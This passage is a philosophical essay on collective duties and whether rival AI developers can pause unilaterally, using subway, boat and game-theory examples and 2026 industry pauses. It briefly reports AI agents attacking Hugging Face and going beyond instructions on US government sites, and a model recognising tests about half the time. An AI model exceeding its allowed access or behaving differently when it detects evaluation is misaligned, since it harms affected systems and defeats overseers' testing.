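This argument is strong when people disagree, but it matters much less in the subway car. If every passenger thinks the assault should stop, any sensible procedure will give the same result. Stanley Bates made a related point against Held in 1971. According to Petersson, he observed that the groups in her examples discuss what to do and so already have an informal way of deciding. Small groups like this are also a difficult case for Collins, who confines the argument to groups that everyone agrees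 are not agents.

Collins's *Group Duties* (2019), reviewed by Gendreau (2020), sorts groups into combinations, coalitions and collectives. On Collins's account, only collectives, which have a shared procedure for making decisions, can have duties of their own. People in other groups still have individual duties to respond to one another, by taking steps towards what the group should achieve or by showing that they are willing to. Collins has also argued that people sometimes have a duty to form a collective, which then takes on the duty to act. In the subway car, the passengers who looked away from the woman asking for help broke duties of this kind.

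### Duties that people have together

In *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'*, Bill Wringe argues that unorganised groups can have duties, even a group as large as humanity. He starts from a point about grammar. "The students entered the building" means that each student entered it, but "the students surrounded the building" does not mean that any one student did. Similarly, "they can lift the rock" may be true of several people though none of them can lift it alone. Wringe argues that a group's duties depend on this plural "can", and that it can apply to people who aren't organised.

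Wringe's main example is a boat that takes on water close to land. If the passengers who can swim jump out, the crew can get the others ashore. The crew are too busy to organise anyone, and there is no time to agree on a procedure. The swimmers all stay aboard, the boat sinks and the others drown. The swimmers could hardly excuse themselves by pointing out that they had no way of deciding as a group. Wringe explains this by arguing that they had a collective obligation to keep the boat afloat, and that each swimmer's obligation to jump followed from it.

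Wringe calls this explanation attractive but not compulsory. Collins's theory can also explain the boat case, because each swimmer can jump and can see that jumping is part of what would save the others. The dispute resembles the one about Adams and his missed lunch, where the parties agreed on what he should do but disagreed about why. Wringe argues elsewhere that collective obligations explain individual ones and cannot be reduced to them.

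The theories disagree more clearly when every individual has an excuse. Schmid reports a case by Sara Rachel Chant in which three people hold one another at gunpoint while a child nearby is dying of thirst. The child needs the last sip from each of their flasks, but anyone who lowers a gun may get somebody shot. Chant concludes that the three together are responsible for the child's death, though none of them is individually. Collins would probably look for individual duties that Chant has overlooked, and there seems to be one, since any of the three could propose that they all lower their guns on a count of three. If they shared no language and could not signal, the case would favour Wringe, but it would also be less obvious that they could have saved the child.

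According to the abstract of *How Social Movements Bear Collective Duties*, Wringe's position requires members to share a sense that they have a duty together. That would be unfortunate, because a car full of callous passengers would then have no duty. The argument from the boat doesn't depend on this condition.

Anne Schwenkenbecher takes a position between these two, arguing that the duty belongs to the people jointly, and neither to a group agent nor to each person singly. In *Getting Our Act Together*, she describes a man who became trapped between a train and the platform in Perth, Australia. Dozens of people pushed the train until it tilted and he could get free. They needed almost no organisation, and it is natural for any of them to think "we ought to do this" before working out what "I" should do.

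### How to tell what a group can do

If groups can have duties, "ought implies can" needs a test for what a group can do. Holly Lawford-Smith's *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions* (2012) asks how anyone could establish this. On her account, as Wringe reports it, a person or group can do something only if it can try and would be reasonably likely to succeed if it tried. A company can try because its managers can adopt a plan, but the subway passengers fail the test because, without organisation, they can't try as a group.

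Lawford-Smith applies the test to the German army in 1940. She says the soldiers could not have launched a coup against Hitler because they had good reason to distrust one another and so could not coordinate. Wringe answers that if each soldier had tried in the right way, they would have stopped him. Both statements seem true. Lawford-Smith's is about what the soldiers could have organised, and Wringe's is about what their combined actions would have achieved.

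On Felix Pinkert's account, which Wringe and Collins both quote, people are immediately able to do something together if exactly one possible pattern of actions stands out as the way to do it, and each believes that she has to do her part in that pattern. If there are five passengers besides the attacker and the victim, ten different pairs could intervene, and no pair stands out. The passengers may still have what Pinkert calls mediated ability, meaning they can first do something that will make them able to act. If Ann points at Ben and says "you and me", one pair stands out.

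Wringe objects that people can succeed without such beliefs. Rescuers may save a whole drowning crew by working out only how to reach the next swimmer each time, merely hoping that it will work. He also argues that if inability depended on belief, people could reduce a group's duty by spreading pessimism. For example, someone could avoid making sacrifices to end world hunger by persuading everyone else that the plan would fail. Adams also escaped his duty easily on the time-indexed view, but he could no longer reach the lunch. People who have talked themselves into despair can usually still do what would help, which is a better reason than the ease of escape to say that their duty survives.

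Schwenkenbecher's definition requires less knowledge. Two people can do something together if each can do a part, the parts are compatible and would together produce the result, and the two could in principle combine them intentionally. Collins also drops the requirement about intention. A group can produce an outcome if each member can do their part in a pattern of behaviour that would *robustly* secure it. Fifty philosophers can all throw darts at a board, but they cannot all hit the bull's-eye, because in most similar situations somebody would miss. Everyone on Earth who can touch their nose could do so at 4pm next Tuesday. It won't happen, but if aliens threatened to destroy the planet otherwise, nobody would doubt that people could manage it.

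Collins concedes that an obligation may require an ability that people can exercise willingly, which is closer to Schwenkenbecher's definition. Ability alone also can't identify who has a duty. In another of Collins's examples, two journalists each know half of a scandal and together can bring down the government. Any larger group that includes them has the same ability, because its other members only have to stay out of the way. Petersson makes a similar point about a man trapped under a girder that any two people could have lifted. Every pair of people who failed to lift it has an equal causal connection to his death, but we blame only those who knew about him and chose not to help.

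### Unwilling people and unable people

These tests concern what would happen if people tried, not how likely they are to try. Suppose ten people each independently have a 90 per cent chance of doing their part. The chance that all ten will is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, even if success is certain once they all do.

David Estlund, a political philosopher, argues that unwillingness does not excuse anyone. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011) he imagines Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the roadside and explains that he is too selfish to do otherwise. The excuse fails because Bill can take his rubbish home, in the sense that he would tend to succeed if he tried and didn't give up. It would be no better if every other human being were just as selfish. A standard may therefore be right even if everybody will predictably fall short of it. Collins agrees to this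 extent, and counts it in favour of the definition above that it "prevents us from claiming inability when we simply lack will".

Estlund's argument works best for duties that a person can fulfil alone. Bill can take his rubbish home whatever other people do, but Ann cannot restrain the attacker unless Ben helps. Estlund illustrates this difficulty in *Utopophobia* (2020) with two doctors whose patient needs an operation. One has to cut and the other has to stitch, and cutting without stitching would only make the patient's death more painful. Each would rather play golf, whatever the other does. The first should not cut, since nobody will stitch, and the second has nothing to stitch. The patient dies because both are unwilling to operate, yet it is hard to find an act that either ought to have performed, given what the other was going to do.

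When people choose what to do, they have to take into account that others will predictably be unwilling to act. A passenger who attacks the bully because the others *ought* to follow may become a second victim. Estlund accepts this. He holds that people have a separate fallback duty when others will fail to do theirs, and that this duty does not cancel the original one. Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent's *own* predictable failures should count, as with Professor Procrastinate, who would agree to review a book and never write the review.

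From Ann's point of view, Ben's unwillingness is a fact about the world that limits what she can achieve. It can excuse her from stepping in, provided she has asked him. It does not excuse Ben or the two of them together, because "we can't, since we won't" is the same excuse as Bill's, made by two people.

### "Nobody builds until it is safe"

Held, Collins and Wringe wrote about assaults, poverty and climate change, and they might not accept the application of their theories to AI. Even extending the subway example to climate change is controversial. In *Collective Inaction and Collective Epistemic Agency*, Doan objects that the bystanders in philosophers' examples are always innocent, face little risk and can solve the whole problem with a single act. Held thought that a random collection of people is responsible only if the right action is obvious to a reasonable person and clearly likely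 to turn out well. Doan worries that this would excuse everyone from responsibility for the problems that most need solving, because those rarely have an obvious solution.

AI developers differ from Held's passengers in ways that mostly strengthen the case for a duty. The passengers are bystanders, whereas the developers are creating the danger. The developers' part in "nobody builds until it is safe" is also easier to do. The outcome requires only that each developer refrain from building without assurance of safety, and each can do this whatever the others do. Refraining, like taking one's rubbish home, needs no skill or luck, so the outcome passes Collins's test for a group ability. "We all make it safe" does not obviously pass, because nobody knows a pattern of actions that would achieve it.

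| Who | Can it decide? | Can it refrain? | Which duty can it bear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | Yes, through its managers and board | Yes, from its own building | Not to build until it has assurance |
| The industry | Not as a whole, unless all the companies accept a common procedure | Yes, if every company does, but no company can guarantee that | For Collins, none of its own: each company must refrain and help to organise the rest. For Wringe and Schwenkenbecher, possibly a shared duty not to build |
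| A state | Yes, through its government and legislature | Yes, from its own projects, and it can forbid companies under its laws to build | Not to build, to restrain its companies and to seek agreement with other states |
| Humanity | No, since there is no world government | Yes, if everyone does | For Collins, none of its own: the duties belong to states, companies and people. For Wringe, possibly a duty on everyone together |

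On all of these theories, companies and states can have duties because they can make decisions. The theories differ on whether the industry or humanity can have duties, but this has little effect on what any company should do. Each company has its own duty not to build, and if it also has a share in a collective duty, it would fulfil that share mainly by not building.

Humanity can refrain from building advanced AI, but nearly everyone already does, because very few people could build it. The restraint that matters is therefore that of a few developers and the governments with power over them. Existing developers can guarantee only that they won't build it themselves. New companies could still enter the industry, and states can do more about that than existing developers can.

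Held's condition that the outcome be clearly favourable is the hardest to satisfy. Amodei thinks that a general halt would be undesirable, and Bostrom thinks that a badly designed pause could do harm. Held suggested that when it is unclear what to do, people may instead be responsible for failing to form a group that can decide. Current efforts to agree on a slowdown are partly attempts to form such a group. Developers who doubt that a halt would be good could still have a duty to take part in these efforts, since the group could also decide against a halt.

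On Collins's account, an industry would gain little by staying disorganised to escape collective duties, because each company would still have its own duty not to build and would also breach its duty to help organise the others. Wringe's argument about gloom applies here too. A company that keeps calling coordination hopeless may make it less likely, but it does not make the other companies unable to stop.

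Companies may reply that, like the German soldiers, they have reason to distrust one another. Distrust is an obstacle, and it may justify a company in demanding evidence that its rivals have stopped. But a soldier who proposed a coup to the wrong person risked betrayal, whereas the head of an AI company can propose a joint halt in public. Even if the rivals refuse, the proposal does the company little harm and shows them that it is ready to stop.

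## Rival AI developers that say they cannot stop alone

Many people in the AI industry say that no company can stop building more powerful systems while its rivals continue. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, explains that every week one company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and best researchers. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz relays a remark by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that some people who build AI want an outside force to stop them because "they feel they can't stop on their own". Mint, an Indian business newspaper, sets out a similar argument about countries, that a pause would not last because the United States and China "desperately fear falling behind each other".

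"We cannot stop alone" may mean that one company cannot stop the others, which is true, since Anthropic has no power over OpenAI's training runs and the United States has none over China's. It may also mean that one company cannot stop itself. Only this second claim, if true, would release a company from a duty not to build, because the duty concerns its own building. Let n stand for "nobody builds" and r for "company i does not build". No company i can ensure that nobody builds (¬◇[i]n), but it does not follow that i cannot ensure that i does not build (¬◇[i]r), which is what the excuse requires.

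People confuse unwillingness to stop with inability partly because they describe what companies want to do as what they can do. Rodriguez's own explanation is that none of them wants to slow down first. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that the leading companies could in theory slow the progress of their models at any time. It says they had not done so because of competition and a White House anxious to stay ahead of China.

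### The pauses of 2026

Whether a company can stop itself is a question of fact, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both did so for short periods.

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions over the summer while gathering information from US government websites. It halted training of its latest models hours later, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and said it expected to pause again.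 Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, so this pause lasted about six days.

OpenAI was less cautious about releasing a finished model. According to Rodriguez, the company had paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, and used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and the testers told OpenAI they could not say whether it was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. Since OpenAI had just paused training for weeks, it could presumably have held Astra back longer.

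Amodei announced a longer delay at Anthropic on 30 November. The company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were making the same move. Anthropic continued smaller experiments. Earlier in the year it had held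 back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei thinks it lost much of a lead of several months as a result.

Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is done. A commenter on a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the pause was just a natural gap between training runs. If so, the delay would be weak evidence that Anthropic can stop. But Anthropic had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that it moved something.

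The pauses also lasted only weeks or months. A company that stopped alone for two years might lose its staff and investors and go bankrupt. That would be terrible for the company, and perhaps for safety research, but the company would still have been able to stop. The evidence from 2026 refutes the claim that competition makes it impossible for a developer to pause while its rivals continue, but it leaves open how much harm a long pause of this kind would do.

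### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out the safeguards the company requires for dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version added that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Rodriguez cites the clause as an example of a company writing competitive pressure into its rules. This is fair, though OpenAI attached conditions. It said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

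The clause allows OpenAI to loosen its requirements but does not oblige it to. The reasoning seems to be that once a dangerous system is already available, a second one adds little danger. This can be true of some dangers, such as cyberattacks. If any criminal can already get help with an attack from one chatbot, a second chatbot that gives the same help may change little. The reasoning is much less plausible for the danger of losing control of a system, since two poorly controlled systems give two chances of disaster. In either case, OpenAI would have to establish a fact about risk, not about its own abilities.

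### An invented race between two companies

The argument for continuing is easier to assess with invented numbers. In this example there are two AI companies, one careful and one careless, and each number is the risk of a catastrophe.

| | Careless company builds | Careless company refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful company builds** | 15% | 10% |
| **Careful company refrains** | 18% | 0% |

The risk is higher when the careless company builds alone than when both build, perhaps because the careful company would have developed defences against its rival's systems. Both companies can refrain together, and then there is no risk at all. But suppose that the careless company is going to build regardless. The argument for building is then:

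1. The careless company will build whatever the careful company does.
2. If so, the risk is 15 per cent if the careful company builds and 18 per cent if it refrains.
3. The careful company ought to choose the option with the lower risk.
4. So the careful company ought to build.

This is a serious argument, and it rests entirely on consequences. Statement 2 compares refraining with another option, which makes sense only if the careful company can refrain.

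The conclusion also depends on the numbers. Suppose the careless company would take more time over its work if it had no rival, so that the risk when it builds alone is 12 per cent instead of 18. Refraining then lowers the risk from 15 to 12 per cent, so by the same reasoning the careful company should stop. Its abilities have not changed, and an inability to refrain would excuse it equally in both cases.

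Statement 1 is usually a guess. Suppose the careless company will certainly build if the careful one does, but there is a chance x that it would stop if the careful one stopped first. The risk from refraining is then 18 × (1 − x) per cent, which is lower than 15 per cent if x is more than one in six. Above that threshold, the careful company should stop even if it thinks its rival probably will not follow.

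The careless company cannot make this argument, because its refraining lowers the risk whatever the careful company does. In real life, however, each company is likely to think that it is the careful one, and one of them will be wrong. Each then concludes from the table that it must build, and believes that it has reduced the risk from 18 per cent to 15. The risk would have been zero if neither had built.

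The table leaves out the benefits of AI, which Bostrom emphasised in his calculation, and the question of whether a company may impose a 15 per cent risk on people who never agreed to it. Someone who rejects statement 3 because people did not consent to the risk will think the careful company should refrain even at 18 per cent.

### The dispute over stopping first

Real versions of this argument have the same structure. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic by supposing that things have about an 80 per cent chance of going right if Anthropic builds quickly and only about 60 per cent if another company does, which would make stopping alone "a bad bet". These figures leave out the possibility that Anthropic's stopping would lead everybody to stop. If the chance of that is y, and things would certainly go well if everybody stopped, then stopping gives a chance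 of success of y + 0.6 × (1 − y), which is more than 0.8 if y is more than one half. So on Dearnaley's figures, the case for continuing assumes that rivals would probably not follow, which may well be true but needs evidence.

In autumn 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander gave the name SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") to the view that companies and countries worried about AI must stop, and that worried employees must resign, even if they expect others to race on. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out Alexander's case against this view. Alexander would prefer a global pause, his "Plan A", but thinks it probably won't happen. He fears that if the most careful companies stop now, they will ruin the alternative, "Plan C".

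Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises Plan C, in which the careful companies first race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause among themselves, work on making one system as safe as possible, and release it just before the careless companies catch up. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post that an AI company sponsored, gives an economic reason for wanting such a lead. Safety measures are expensive, and a company with a lead can afford them. If the leaders paused, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. But Decker also thinks that AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years. If that is right, a short pause now would give a careless rival little chance to do harm.

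Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that Plan C fails a version of the Golden Rule, under which people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. Every competitor can adopt the rule "We are the good ones, so we must get there first", and if they all do, the result is the race. This is a strong objection to a company that is merely confident of its own virtue, but a company that really is more careful than its rivals can reply that a rule that would be good if everyone followed it may be a poor guide when others will not.

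Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause may fail and that the world must prepare for that, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that moderate forms of stopping first would harm Plan C, and he thinks that people who resign and raise the alarm make a global pause more likely. If he is right, the chance that others follow a company that stops is higher than Alexander assumes.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company stop its capabilities research, on terms that suit its own organisation, and move the staff to alignment and its products. If the others do not follow, it resumes. Such a pause would test statement 1, and if the rivals kept building, the company would have given up only part of its lead. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really followed, and that companies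 seldom act on such evidence.

### Professor Procrastinate

The race argument takes a rival's future choice as given. Companies may want to treat their own future choices the same way, and argue that there is no point in starting a pause they would soon abandon. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter examined predictions of this kind in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). In their example, an editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person to review it and has the time, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write the review. If he declines, the editor will find someone less expert who will finish on time. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, and the worst is that he accepts and doesn't write it.

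Jackson and Pargetter say that Professor Procrastinate ought to decline the invitation to review the book. On their view, called actualism, whether he ought to accept depends on what would actually happen if he did. If he accepted, nobody would review the book. Possibilists say that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best thing he can do.

Let a stand for "he accepts" and w for "he writes the review". Both sides agree that he ought to accept and write, O(a ∧ w). This implies O a by the entailment rule that caused the trouble in the gentle murder puzzle. Possibilists keep the rule, but Jackson and Pargetter have to reject it because they hold that he ought to accept and write and also that he ought not to accept.

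Actualism seems too lenient on the professor, because his laziness exempts him from accepting, which a harder-working colleague would have a duty to do. Possibilism advises him to accept, which will predictably leave the editor without a review. Both sides agree that he can write it, though, and on both views he does wrong if he accepts and then writes nothing.

In Plan C, racing ahead corresponds to the professor accepting the task, and stopping at the dangerous point corresponds to writing the review. If racing and then stopping is the best course, a possibilist will say that a careful company ought to do both. An actualist will first ask whether the company would actually stop, with a rival perhaps two months behind and billions already spent on the next model. If it would not, the actualist will say that it ought not to enter the race on the strength of that plan. So neither view supports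 a company that says it has to race now and will be unable to stop later.

Suppose a company considering a unilateral pause would abandon it within a month, and a broken pause would do more harm than none because nobody would believe the next one. An actualist may advise the company not to start, while a possibilist will tell it to start and keep going. But to rely on the actualist's argument, the company would have to say publicly that it expects its own leaders to give in, which is a good reason for a government to decide instead.

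Agents also have some control over what they would later do. The professor could ask the editor to telephone every week. A company could let outsiders decide when its pause ends, or support a law that determines this. An actualist who learns that the company has done so will revise the advice, because what would happen has changed.

### Investors, spending plans and the aim to be first

Companies can make it harder for themselves to stop. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) noted in September that Anthropic was winning the race and, as it prepared to sell shares, was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, xAI, whose head Elon Musk has endorsed a slowdown, raised $20 billion to speed up its work. *We Should Slow Down* (2026) expresses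 concern that the two leading companies are driven by competition and the need to pay off debts and justify their valuations. Being first can also become a matter of principle. Shapira's *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, as saying, "You can't do safety from second place".

If such commitments ever left a company truly unable to stop, the inability would be self-inflicted, and the court's answer to the trawler firm would apply. The company's promises to investors do not justify endangering people who had no part in them, just as a courier's promise to arrive by noon does not justify speeding past a school.

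Mostly, these commitments make stopping more expensive, not impossible. Anthropic's prospectus warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, as Tech Trenches reports. Investors who bought the shares had this warning, so they can hardly claim that Anthropic promised to develop AI as fast as possible. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. On the day that Amodei announced the delay, the shares closed 15.9 per cent higher, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the essay may not have caused the rise. Still, a short delay did not drive investors away. OpenAI said in September that it would not go public this year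 while it continued its safety efforts.

Competitive pressure can explain very bad decisions. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max because it was under pressure to catch up with Airbus. People don't conclude from this that Boeing was unable to tell the truth about the aircraft.

Debt might create a harder case. Suppose a company has borrowed so much that pausing for a year would make it insolvent, and its creditors would then sell its models to a careless rival. The company could still stop building, but it could no longer both stop and keep its models in safe hands. It would have breached an earlier duty not to borrow on those terms.

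By contrast, OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of developing AGI could become a race without time for safety. A typical trigger for the promise would be a better than even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

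A company that sincerely promises to stop must believe that it can, so the Charter is hard to reconcile with a later plea that OpenAI cannot stop alone. The Charter requires OpenAI to help a careful rival that is ahead, while the competitor clause lets it loosen its safeguards when a rival is careless. Both rules can be in force at once, but OpenAI decides which kind of rival it faces and has a strong interest in not finding a careful one. According to Karpf, Anthropic was ahead in September, when Altman publicly agreed with Amodei about slowing down. OpenAI might deny that Anthropic is close enough to AGI or shares its values. If it accepts both points, the Charter requires it to give up the race even if no one else stops.

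The Charter also said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AGI affects society, which was a reason to stay in the race. Heck made much the same point eight years later in the remark about second place. Amodei concedes in a footnote that his "Race to the Top", in which good practice spreads from one company to others, still works to some extent for a company that is not leading.

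### Attempts to make a joint slowdown possible

Nobody can make all the AI companies stop at once, but the companies and their governments could build a way to do it. By early August, employees of the leading AI companies were circulating an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,300 of them eventually signed, according to Shapira. *We Should Slow Down* supports the letter on the grounds that society is fragile and needs time to adapt.

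Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took up the phrase in September. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a more capable swarm of badly aligned agents might do. He argued that pausing made little sense in 2023, when nobody knew what to do with the time, but that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

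Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic took the first step alone, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies face legal obstacles and need government support, but Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for a law or for an exemption from antitrust rules, which restrict agreements between competitors. Those rules may stop rivals from agreeing to build less, but they do not require any company to build.

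On 30 November Amodei added proposals for a law that would, among other things, block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety measures. This conditional requirement would apply to his rivals too. UA.News also describes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger new model to improve later ones.

A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The industry would raise these limits as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman want shared rules because a cautious company would otherwise lose to careless ones. UA.News notes that they did not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. But they wrote that OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than build it and have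 humans lose control, and a company can say this only if it thinks it could choose not to build it.

Countries have made less progress. Condon reports that Trump and Xi agreed in September to share information on AI dangers and to coordinate on safety, and Amodei welcomed a new hotline for reporting incidents. Trump then described a decision not to slow down, telling reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Chinese critics called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook". They have a point, since Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps restricting China's supply of advanced chips. He may be right that both are necessary, but the restrictions give China a reason to doubt that the slowdown is about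 safety.

Some critics distrust the proposals because of who is making them. Karpf asks why the head of the leading company should decide how fast the others go, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules that suit it. These are good reasons to let governments write the rules, but not to go without rules. Others doubt the measures will work. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they have secrets to protect. Rodriguez likes the idea of checkpoints that a model must pass, but notes that they depend on safety tests, which a model may recognise as tests. A limit on computing power avoids this problem, though engineers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power.

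Mint's argument that fear would soon end any pause is the most general doubt. It is a prediction about what governments will choose, so the reply to Bill, who said he was too selfish to take his rubbish home, also applies here. The prediction is also uncertain. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, told Common Dreams that China is also concerned about existential risk, and that giving up on international policy too early is "a loser attitude".

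### What a company owes if only coordination will work

A company may be right that stopping alone would do more harm than good and that only a joint slowdown would help. That judgment relies on a prediction about how its rivals will act, and the company's own conduct can make the prediction more or less likely to come true.

A company that says it cannot stop alone should first say publicly whether it would accept a joint slowdown. Mowshowitz repeats Alexander's request that Amodei say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Amodei calls pausing infeasible and undesirable. If he would refuse a pause even if everyone else joined, the lack of coordination is not what is stopping him, and he should rely on his other reasons, such as the benefits of AI. The same question is open for Meta. Its AI chief, Alexander Wang, warned in November that people could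 lose control of superintelligence, but the statistician Will Fithian noticed that he did not say Meta would slow down. Fithian suggested stopping the training of new frontier models at once and negotiating with China to make the halt international.

An offer to stop must also be one that rivals could accept. Tech Trenches complains that an earlier Anthropic pledge, which applied only if every rival did the same, "never has to be kept", since one of them will always refuse. A more useful offer would name the few companies whose participation matters, specify what each would stop doing, and let evaluators check compliance. It could start with a short pause, as Irving suggests. In the invented example, the careful company needed only a chance of more than one in six that its rival would follow.

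The company should also support laws that would bind it along with everyone else. Its lobbying is good evidence of whether it does, because a company can use lobbying to ask for the power it says it lacks. UA.News reports that a draft bill Anthropic was promoting leaked in October, and that one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it, partly over whether federal rules would override state laws. Amodei now says that a federal law should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed. A company that expects to need to stop one day should also avoid debts and promises that would make stopping ruinous. If it keeps building without adequate safeguards, it owes the public the candour discussed in the case of Anthropic's pledge.

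Finally, a company that justifies its own building by predicting that its rivals will never stop has to keep checking that prediction. In September Altman publicly agreed that the industry needed to slow down, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". They may not have meant it, or may have meant something much weaker than stopping. The company should put a specific proposal to its rivals and publish their answers.
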